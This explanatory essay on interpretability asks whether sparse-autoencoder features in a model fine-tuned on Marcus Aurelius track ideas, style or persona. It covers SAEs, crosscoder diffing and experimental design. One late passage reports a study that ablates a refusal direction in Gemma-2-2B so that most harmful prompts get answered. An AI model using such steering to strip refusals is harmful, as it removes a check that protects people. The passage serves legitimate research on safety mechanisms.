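# Whether sparse features in fine-tuned language models track concepts or an author's style

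## Sparse features, fine-tuning, and why an author's ideas and style are hard to tell apart

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts, and a model fine-tuned on one author will usually start to write like that author. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute and how, try to find out what changed inside the network to produce the new behaviour. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which are entries in a large dictionary. After fine-tuning, some of these features respond to the new author's text.

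It is hard to tell what a feature stands for when it is active almost only on one author's writing. Blackwell's *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model* describes fine-tuning a small model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and asking whether its internals had come to track the language, the philosophy or both. Suppose a feature is active on passages from the *Meditations* and on almost nothing else. In an older translation, those passages all combine Stoic ideas, archaic words such as "thou" and "canst", and the voice of a ruler lecturing himself in private about duty and death. The feature could therefore stand for Stoicism, archaic English or the emperor's voice.

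The readings predict different behaviour. Suppose someone complains to the model about a late train. If the tuning taught the model a philosophy, it might advise them, in ordinary modern English, to accept what they cannot control. If the tuning taught only an archaic style, the model might give them the timetable and use words like "thou".

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the list. An activation is the list the model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that list has 12,288 entries. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.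 The higher the score, the more likely that token is to come next.

By the middle layers, the activation at the word "soul" depends on much more than the word itself. It can also carry information about the subject of the passage, the grammar around the word, and perhaps who is speaking, all added together in the same list of numbers.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses to separate the sum into its parts. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving further along a direction means more of that concept. The second, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

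### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild $h$ from those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad h \approx \hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The vector $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b$ and $c$ are constants that the SAE learns along with everything else. Training minimises

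$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared error pushes the SAE to rebuild the activation accurately. The second term charges it for every active feature, in proportion to strength, so that it gets by with few of them. (Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise shrink all the strengths, lengthen all the directions and pay almost nothing.)

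A toy case shows what this does to an author's text. Let activations have just two numbers, the first for how Stoic the context is and the second for how archaic. Give the dictionary three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. Let the rows of $W_{enc}$ be $(1, -\tfrac34)$, $(-\tfrac43, 1)$ and $(\tfrac53, \tfrac54)$, with $b = (0, 0, -5)$ and $c = 0$. Three tokens then come out like this:

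| Token from | $h$ | $f$ | Rebuilt as | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a modern essay on Stoicism | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | $3d_1$ | $3\lambda$ |
| an archaic soup recipe | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | $4d_2$ | $4\lambda$ |
| an archaic translation of Marcus | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | $5d_3$ | $5\lambda$ |

All three rebuilds are exact. The SAE could also have rebuilt the last token as $3d_1 + 4d_2$, which keeps the Stoic and archaic parts separate. That would incur a penalty of $7\lambda$, more than the blend does. If the SAE saw only the translation, without the essay and the recipe, the third feature would be enough to rebuild it, and learning the other two would not lower the loss. The SAE would then have one feature for "Marcus", and the question of whether that feature is about Stoicism or about "thou" would have no answer.

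Real dictionaries are much bigger and are usually trained on more varied text, so we would need to test whether any particular feature is a blend of this kind. No one knows the right number of features in advance, either. Sankaran (2026) points out in the course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* that a single San Francisco feature in a dictionary of one million features splits into several finer ones in a dictionary of 34 million. A feature that covers both an author's ideas and wording may or may not split in the same way.

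The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could easily include part of an author's style. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active over ten million tokens.

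SAEs became popular because single neurons, the network's own units, seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and at Anthropic argued that neurons are often interpretable too. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But even a neuron with one main job could track either a concept or a style. A neuron that responds to Marcus Aurelius, for example, could be responding to Stoicism or to the word "thou".

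### What fine-tuning on one author teaches

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, but that is expensive, and many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and add a small trainable update to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is tiny compared with $d$ and $k$. For a square matrix of GPT-3's size, a full update would have about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 have 98,304 together. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original, and training then changes it.

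For an input $x$, the update adds $BAx$ to the matrix's output. This is a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the update can change the output only along those few directions. Nothing reserves some of these directions for ideas and others for wording. The training objective is only to raise the probability of each next token in the author's text, so a better prediction of "thou" lowers the loss in the same way as a better prediction of "virtue".

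*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models on the works of eight authors, each model on a single author's works, and then did the same with altered versions of the texts. When a placeholder replaced every function word ("the", "of", "but"), the models still reliably picked up author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors. They did so for five when only the function words were kept, and for three when only the parts of speech were kept. So for most of these authors, the content words and the grammar each carry a usable signal, and a model trained on the intact text gets both.

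Even this experiment does not cleanly separate topic from style. The content-word version keeps the author's vocabulary as well as the author's themes, and a preference for "equanimity" over "calm" is part of style. Authorship researchers have long worried about this problem. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) lists whether style and content can be separated as an open question, and mentions earlier work that found it difficult to transfer stylistic features to a text while preserving its content.

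### Comparing the model before and after

Model diffing compares the internals of two models, typically a model before and after fine-tuning, to find out how they differ. The name comes from software, where programmers review only the lines that changed between two versions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the method is attractive because researchers need not know beforehand what to look for, whereas a behavioural test finds only the behaviour it tests for.

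A crosscoder is an SAE that trains on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single set of strengths from the two activations together, then rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{base}h^{base} + W^{ft}h^{ft} + b), \qquad \hat h^{base} = c^{base} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{base}, \qquad \hat h^{ft} = c^{ft} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{ft}$$

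Every feature therefore has two directions, one per model, and their lengths show which model makes use of it. The usual measure is

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{ft}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{ft}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert}$$

A ratio near 0.5 means a feature is shared, and a ratio near 1 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model, although standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features even where the models differ. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features, the ratios fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to it, and the rest were shared. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features.

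In the Marcus Aurelius case, a ratio near 1 suggests that fine-tuning introduced the feature. But fine-tuning on the same book introduced both the Stoicism and the "thou", so we can't tell from the ratio which one the feature tracks.

### How features get their labels

An SAE doesn't name its features. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues print excerpts from the top 20 texts for the features they discuss, and one feature got its label because its excerpts are all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so another language model reads the texts. In the procedure Sankaran describes, the researcher samples texts across the range of activation strengths and asks the model for a short description of what they have in common. The model is then given the description and some new texts,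 and predicts how active the feature is on each. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A description scores well if it picks out the passages where the feature is active. If the Stoic passages in the sample are exactly the archaic ones, the labels "Stoic philosophy" and "archaic English" predict the same passages and get the same score. A labelling model will still output one of them, and that label will look like evidence of what the feature tracks.

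A check that looks stricter has the same gap. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly a thousand activating examples per feature, from 0 for a label with no relevance to the text to 3 for a label that cleanly identifies it. Strong activations scored very well and weak ones scored worse (the bridge feature responds a little to other San Francisco landmarks). But the check only tests whether the label fits texts where the feature is already active. If someone labelled an archaic-English feature "Stoicism" and tested it on Marcus Aurelius, every example would score 3. The reverse test would expose the mistake by checking whether the feature activates on all text that fits the label, including modern Stoic essays, but the researchers found this harder to quantify.

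Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) make a related criticism in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, noting that labels of this kind are based entirely on the activating texts and so don't show what the feature does to the model's output. They borrow a two-part standard from the philosopher Freiesleben: a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. This standard is better than a label, but a feature can easily meet the first condition by accident. If all the available Stoic text is archaic, a feature for archaic English will be active on every instance of Stoicism.

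The other source of labels is the logit lens, which is based on how a feature would affect the output and ignores the input. It multiplies the feature's direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix, as if the direction were the model's final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Blackwell reports two such lists for the Marcus Aurelius model. One contains "shouldn", "isn", "hasn" and "wouldn", which are the first parts of contractions. Blackwell interprets this feature as detecting the avoidance of contractions, because the old translations write "do not". The other list contains "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity", which Blackwell interprets as Stoic vocabulary.

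The first list looks like style, but it would fit a feature for using contractions at least as well as one for avoiding them. Knowledge of the training text settled which it was. The second list is harder to classify, because Stoics write about equanimity and some translators also like the word "equanimity". A list of single words can't show whether the model has learned a claim about equanimity or just a tendency to use the word. Some features yield no usable list because, according to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), their scores do not concentrate on any token.

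Newer labelling prompts use both methods. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labelling model the top texts and the logit-lens list, warns it that the list can be noisy, and instructs it to merge the two into one label when they agree and to answer "Uninterpretable" when neither makes sense. Agreement is weaker evidence than usual when there is only one author, though, because the texts and the word list both reflect the same book, in which the ideas and the wording always occur together.

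*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason to distrust a label that merely sounds right. It cites reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Topic, philosophy, style and persona

One workable way to judge whether a feature's label is right is to define each candidate label by the changes to a text that should not affect the feature's activity.

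A topic is what a text is about, whatever its wording. A feature for Stoicism should respond to an admiring essay, an encyclopedia entry and a hostile review on the subject, in any language. Some features do seem to behave this way. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to text, and it can't be responding to vocabulary or syntax in a photograph.

A philosophy is narrower, a set of claims that a writer can restate in other words. One Stoic claim is that our judgments about events harm us, not the events themselves. A feature for that claim should be active on "the traffic isn't what's upsetting you, it's what you keep telling yourself about the traffic", which mentions neither Stoics nor virtue. Its activation should drop on an essay that repeatedly names Marcus Aurelius but argues that he was wrong.

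Style is how a text is worded, including its vocabulary, syntax and punctuation, regardless of its subject. Archaic English is also a register, a variety of language used in a certain kind of situation, like legal or conversational English. A feature for archaic English should be as active on the soup recipe as on the *Meditations*.

A persona is a character with stable attitudes and manner that the model speaks as, across topics. It is the hardest of the four to define because it includes some of the other three, such as Marcus's opinions and his way of expressing them. It differs from them because it depends on who is speaking. When a historian quotes Marcus at length, the text contains Marcus's claims and wording, but the historian is still the speaker.

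| A feature for | should stay active when | and should drop when |
|---|---|---|
| the topic of Stoicism | the wording, the language or the author's verdict changes | the text moves to another subject |
| Stoic philosophy | the same claims appear in new words or about new things | the text argues against the claims |
| archaic style | the subject and the claims change | someone rewrites the text in plain modern English |
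| the emperor's persona | the emperor turns to another subject | someone else is speaking, even to quote him |

A real feature may match none of these rows. It could be a blend that responds only when two of the conditions hold together, like the third feature in the toy dictionary. A persona may also be spread over many features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for "sycophantic", "evil" and "hallucinating" behaviour in one of Meta's Llama models, found by a method that uses no dictionary, and compared each with all 131,072 features of their crosscoder. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the closest matches were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. If the emperor's persona is also spread over many features, searching the dictionary one feature at a time could miss it even though the model had learned it.

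## Designing a comparison that separates topic, style and persona

The simplest test of a feature compares its activity on the author's text with its activity on text that shares neither the topic nor the style of the training data. A large gap shows that the feature is not simply active on all text. But the *Meditations* differs from a plumbing manual in subject, claims, wording and speaker, and a feature that tracks any one of these would produce the gap.

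A crossed design varies the author and the topic separately. It uses passages by author A, whose writing the model trained on, and by another author, B, each writing on topics 1 and 2. Unrelated text makes a fifth group. The four combinations of author and topic form what statisticians call a factorial experiment. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the method's history, credits its development in agricultural research chiefly to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher argued that this design yields more knowledge from the same number of observations. Here, every passage counts in both the comparison of authors and the comparison of topics. He also pointed out that an experimenter can find out whether two factors interact only by testing one of them both with and without the other.

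### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has trained on A's writing about Stoicism, and B is a modern writer who has also written about Stoicism. The table gives the mean activation of two features on each kind of text.

| Text | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| A on Stoicism | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A on other matters | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| B on Stoicism | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| B on other matters | 0.3 | 0.2 |
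| unrelated text | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A researcher who compared only the training text with unrelated text would find a gap of 1.8 for both features and could not tell them apart. With all four cells, there are three things to calculate. Let $A_S$ be the mean for A on Stoicism, $A_O$ the mean for A on other matters, and so on:

$$\text{author effect} = \frac{A_S + A_O}{2} - \frac{B_S + B_O}{2}, \qquad \text{topic effect} = \frac{A_S + B_S}{2} - \frac{A_O + B_O}{2}$$

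$$\text{interaction} = (A_S - A_O) - (B_S - B_O)$$

Feature X has an author effect of 1.55 and a topic effect of 0.15. It stays active when author A writes about something other than Stoicism and is nearly off when author B writes about Stoicism. Feature Y has an author effect of 0.2 and a topic effect of 1.6, so it is active when either author writes about Stoicism.

A feature that is active when A writes about other matters isn't a feature for Stoicism, and one that is active when B writes about Stoicism isn't a feature for A's style. The cell for B on other matters is a baseline, and its value should be close to the value for unrelated text. If it were 1.5 while unrelated text stayed at 0.2, the feature would probably track something that all four cells share, such as literary prose. Some of B's passages on Stoicism should defend the Stoics and others should attack them. This helps distinguish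 Stoic philosophy from the topic of Stoicism, because a feature for the philosophy should be less active on the attacks.

The interaction matters when a feature responds only to a combination of author and topic. The blended feature in the toy dictionary had a strength of 5 on the archaic translation of Marcus and 0 on both the modern essay and the archaic soup recipe. It would also be 0 on a modern soup recipe. If archaic text stands in for author A, the interaction is 5, which shows that the feature responds only to the combination. The author and topic effects are both 2.5, and without the interaction they would suggest that the feature responds to either one. For X and Y the interactions are 0.1 and 0.2, small enough to interpret the author and topic effects separately.

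### Topic control in authorship research

Authorship researchers also risk confusing style with topic. They have usually judged a method by how often it identifies the author of an anonymous text, and a method can do well on that test by learning what each author writes about.

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed a test to identify the source of an authorship classifier's errors. They divided twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups of six, trained the classifier on a different topic for each group, then swapped the topics for testing. A classifier that had learned topics would pick a writer from the wrong group, while one that had learned style imperfectly would tend to confuse writers within a group.

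Two of their methods had almost the same accuracy on an ordinary test with unseen topics. A classifier that used sequences of parts of speech got 71.0%, and one built on the pretrained language model BERT got 71.1%. On the swapped test, the part-of-speech classifier picked the wrong group 16.6% of the time and the BERT classifier 39.6%. As with features X and Y, the ordinary test score alone did not show the large difference in what the two methods had learned.

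In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained models on a related task, deciding whether two Reddit posts have the same author. They drew the different-author pairs at random from the whole sample, from the same forum or from the same conversation. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on random pairs scored up to 0.79 on random pairs but only 0.58 on same-conversation pairs. Models trained on same-conversation pairs scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on every test. Even same-conversation pairs can differ in content that identifies the author. If one person writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", content alone shows that they are different people.

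Later work has matched the content more exactly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, used English translations of the Bible, which put the same verses in different words. They define the overlap between styles as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once you know which verses it contains. At $\alpha = 0$ the verses give the translation away completely, and at $\alpha = 1$ they give no clue. With two translations, a classifier that trained at $\alpha = 0$ was 94.9% accurate on a test of the same kind. At $\alpha = 1$ its accuracy fell to 55.3%, barely better than a coin flip. A classifier that trained at $\alpha = 1$ stayed between 85.9% and 88.6% on every test. So the translations did differ in style enough to tell them apart, and the first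 classifier had mostly not learned the difference because it didn't need to. Fine-tuning on a single author is in effect the $\alpha = 0$ case.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe the same confusion in terms of probability. Author $a$ has a distribution $C_a$ over things to write about and a distribution $S_a(t \mid c)$ over ways to put content $c$ into a text $t$. A reader sees only the mixture:

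$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c)$$

Comparing A and B on the same topic holds $c$ roughly fixed while the author changes. Wang and colleagues instead tried to remove the content from the activations. They had a language model rewrite each passage as style-neutral statements, trained a LoRA adapter on those statements, and estimated content from the directions the adapter relied on most. They then projected these directions out of the activations and trained a second adapter on the original text. Its accuracy at naming authors was up to 29% higher than that of the best earlier method across three benchmarks. This is some evidence that style and content are partly separable inside a model, though the method removes only the strongest content directions, at selected points in the network.

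Filling the cells properly is harder than their labels suggest. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that test sets labelled "cross-topic" can still overlap with the topics of the training data. If A's letters about the harvest often mention duty and death, feature Y would be active in the cell for A on other matters, and a topic feature would seem to have an author effect. Measures of style can also pick up topic. According to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Mikros and Argiri tested several style measures that were topic-neutral in theory and found that many correlated with topic.

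### Adding a paraphrase and a change of speaker

An author effect includes every difference between A and B, even trivial ones. When Wegmann and colleagues clustered posts with their best style model, 90% of the posts in one cluster used a type of apostrophe that practically none of the other posts used. Two editions of a book can differ in the same way, so it makes sense to standardise punctuation first. A few words can also produce the whole effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the features it examined, depending on the model and data, had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. Adding such words to unrelated text directly tests whether they produce the effect.

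Once the trivial causes are gone, feature X could still track either A's style or A's persona. Two rewrites can separate them. A modern paraphrase keeps the speaker and the claims but changes the wording. A switch to the third person keeps most of the wording but changes who is speaking, so that "I must not resent the cook" becomes "he told himself that he must not resent the cook". The best passages to rewrite are A's on other matters, where Stoicism can't be the cause. Again with invented numbers, the results might look like this:

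| Version of A on other matters | If X tracks archaic style | If X tracks the persona |
|---|---|---|
| original wording, first person | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| modern paraphrase, first person | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| original wording, third person | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| modern paraphrase, third person | 0.2 | 0.3 |

This is another crossed design, with wording and speaker as the factors. In the style column, wording has an effect of 1.5 and speaker has an effect of 0.1. In the persona column, wording has an effect of 0.1 and speaker has an effect of 1.4.

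A feature for the word "I" would also become less active when A's text is rewritten in the third person, so it could be mistaken for a persona feature. Rewriting B's text in the same way helps distinguish the two. A pronoun feature will become less active there too, whereas a feature for A's persona should be nearly inactive in B's text even before the rewrite.

Paraphrasing a text to remove its author's style also doesn't remove every clue to who wrote it. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier identified the right author for 53.2% of the original texts and 31.0% of the paraphrased ones. The study therefore treats 31.0% as the accuracy that content alone can produce and measures style relative to that baseline. Similarly, if a feature stays partly active after a paraphrase, the remaining activity may come from the author's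 favourite subjects.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, changed the instruction before a response instead of rewriting the response. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was identical token for token, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. Nadaf built similar contrasts for topic and for style, such as formal against casual and terse against florid, then measured how far the resulting sets of directions overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Persona overlapped with style by 0.182 and with topic by 0.097, while two random sets would overlap by about 0.0016.

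In that model, persona was mostly distinct from style but not independent of it, which is plausible, since a reckless person probably writes a bit differently from a cautious one. Nadaf notes that other ways of building the contrasts could place the boundary between persona and style differently. An earlier version of the experiment used a single formal-versus-casual pair for style in every subject area, which made style look more uniform than it was. The final version used twelve varied pairs for each kind of contrast. The method compares whole sets of directions, so it could detect a persona spread over many SAE features.

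### Measuring the difference

The effects above are differences of means, in the same units as the activations. Those units vary from feature to feature, so a gap of 1.55 may be huge for one feature and ordinary for another. Cohen's $d$ divides the gap by the standard deviation $s$ within the groups. AUC is the probability that a random passage from group 1 has a higher activation than a random passage from group 2, with ties counting half:

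$$d = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = P(x_1 > x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x_1 = x_2)$$

The difference in means, $d$ and AUC can disagree badly on SAE features, which are off most of the time. Take two invented features whose means are both 2.0 higher on A than on B. The first has a mean of 2.2 on A's passages and 0.2 on B's, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, so its $d$ is 20 and its AUC is essentially 1. The second has a strength of 20 on one in ten of A's passages and is off everywhere else. Its $d$ is about 0.5 and its AUC is 0.55, close to chance, even though every passage that activates it is by A. A feature for the word "canst" might well behave like this. It helps to also report the share of passages on which a feature is active.

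Nadaf points out that Cohen's $d$ also grows without limit as the spread approaches zero, so a difference of a few percent in the mean can give a $d$ of 7 or 8. Nadaf reports effect sizes but judges significance with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels or flip the signs of the differences thousands of times and count how often the result is as large as the real one.

Matched texts make small effects much easier to see. One of Nadaf's contrasts has a $d$ of 0.08 if we treat the two conditions as independent samples and 0.50 if we compare them within each test prompt. So a researcher should subtract the activation on each paraphrase from the activation on its original before averaging.

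All of these measures describe when a feature is active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that differences of means, correlations and rank tests do not in general determine how changing the feature would affect the output. Measuring that effect requires ablation or steering.

### Statistical traps

A feature may respond to sentences the model has memorised. In the worked example, only the cell for A on Stoicism contains training text, so a memory feature would be active only there. A feature that blends topic and style would show the same pattern, with a large interaction. To tell them apart, the researcher can keep some of A's chapters on Stoicism out of the fine-tuning data. Only a blend will be active on the held-out chapters. This test is less reliable for a famous book, because the original model was probably already trained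 on all of it.

Differences in passage length can create a spurious effect. Suppose a feature has a strength of 40 on the first token of every text and is off after that. Its mean is 2.0 on a 20-token aphorism and 0.2 on a 200-token extract from a manual, which reproduces the whole gap between training text and unrelated text in the example. Some models do produce enormous values at a few positions, which Delisle and Tan (2026) studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In Llama-3.1-8B these values occur mainly at the first position, and leaving it out cuts the share of the activations' variance along one dominant direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7% without the first position, so dropping that token isn't always enough. Taking the maximum instead of the mean has the opposite bias, since a long passage has more chances to contain a high value.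 Cutting all the texts to the same length is safest. Guo and colleagues compare only prompts of equal length, because pooling different lengths would largely compare lengths and answers instead.

Another mistake is to treat chunks of the same essay as independent, when they share its subject, mood and translator. If ten essays yield 500 chunks, and the correlation between chunks of the same essay is 0.5, they carry about as much information as $500 / (1 + 49 \times 0.5) \approx 20$ independent chunks. Treating all 500 as independent doesn't change the estimated effect, but it makes the error bars about five times too narrow. One set of 5,200 model answers in Nadaf's study came from only eight distinct questions, and Nadaf counts it as eight units. The usual fix is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole documents to estimate the uncertainty. Resampling can't make up for having only one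 author B, though. Something peculiar to B might be switching feature X off, and only testing more authors can settle that.

Training also involves chance. The random seed determines the starting values of a LoRA adapter and the order of the training data, so a different seed can produce a different model. Wegmann and colleagues had to retrain five of their 18 models with new seeds because the first attempts learned nothing. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which tests whether a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, used five seeds per condition and calculated confidence intervals across them. Its roughly 1,094 runs took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or less than half an hour each, so computing time is a poor reason to fine-tune a small model with only one seed.

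The SAE also has its own training seed. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Those SAEs kept the 64 most active features for each token and had no penalty on activation strength. When the loss included such a penalty, like the one described earlier, between 95% and 100% of the top 50 had a match. Feature numbers don't correspond across dictionaries, so a replication should look for a feature with a similar direction and the same pattern across the cells.

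Testing every feature in a dictionary can produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 12,000 features at the 1% level and none has a real effect, about 120 will still pass. If only 300 of them are active on the texts, testing just those reduces the expected number of false positives to about 3. The filter must not use the author or topic labels, or it will favor features that match those labels by chance.

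Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested the 512 most active features of a small model for a link to positive or negative sentiment. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the sentiment labels, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their copies. With a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed, and about 13 of them would be false alarms. The method limits mistakes only among the features it keeps, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations.

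A strong enough result can survive even a crude correction for testing many features. *Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) used texts that crossed formal with emotional language and searched 7,500 SAE features for those whose activity differed most between the conditions. The top feature had a p-value of $2.85 \times 10^{-9}$, which is still only about 0.00002 after multiplying by 7,500 to account for the search.

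## Comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could teach a model to write like Marcus Aurelius by adding a direction that the original model never used, or by changing when and how strongly the model uses directions it already had. The original model's training data almost certainly included plenty of archaic English and something about the Stoics, so the model probably has features for both. Even if a feature is new, it could track either a style or a philosophy. Researchers can test an old feature in the original model, but a new one may be missing from every dictionary they already have.

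### Applying the original dictionary to the tuned model

One check is to run an SAE trained on the original model, unchanged, on the tuned model's activations. If it reconstructs them well, the old directions are probably enough to describe most of what the tuned model does. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature Drift* with six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and their chat versions, which the developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Switching the original models from general text to chat logs raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat models then raised it by another 2–3%, so the change in text caused more of the loss than the fine-tuning did.

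Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning recombines concepts the model already has, which they call feature drift. To rule out the two models having the same activations, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on identical text and kept only the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which left 13–17% of the tokens, depending on the layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was between 0.3 and 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The SAE kept the 100 most active features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

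This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the tokens where the activations differed most, so the active features were likely to differ there too. The error was also 30–70% as large as the difference between the models, so it could easily include something the old dictionary lacks.

Their case study is more convincing. Chat models refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found a single direction in activation space that controls this. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers calculated it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. They then ranked the original dictionary's features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions, once in the original model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists had only 5 features in common. From each list they built the closest match they could to the refusal direction:

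| Direction built from the top 64 features in | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing it | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| the chat model | about 10% | about 50% |
| the original model | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any removal, all the responses to harmful prompts were safe. So directions from the original dictionary can control refusal, and fine-tuning changed which of them are active on harmful requests. But the direction built from the chat model's list has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Fine-tuning could have added some of the rest. The original model has no chat template, so its prompts were formatted differently, which may explain part of the difference between the lists.

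*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), a study of narrower fine-tuning, seems to suggest the opposite. Chopra tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The raw activations barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at every layer tested. But when Chopra ran the original model's SAE on them, the similarity between feature strengths before and after tuning was as low as 0.557, for logical inference at layer 22 of 26.

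A toy example shows how an old dictionary can still work on a tuned model even when the feature strengths look very different. Let the original activation be $(10, 0)$ and the tuned one $(10, 2)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Give the SAE two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, an identity matrix for $W_{enc}$, and the constants $b = (-9, 0)$ and $c = (9, 0)$. Here $b$ removes most of the large first number that both activations share, and $c$ adds it back. The feature strengths are then $(1, 0)$ before tuning and $(1, 2)$ after it, with a cosine similarity of only 0.45. The SAE still reconstructs both activations exactly, so it needs no new feature.

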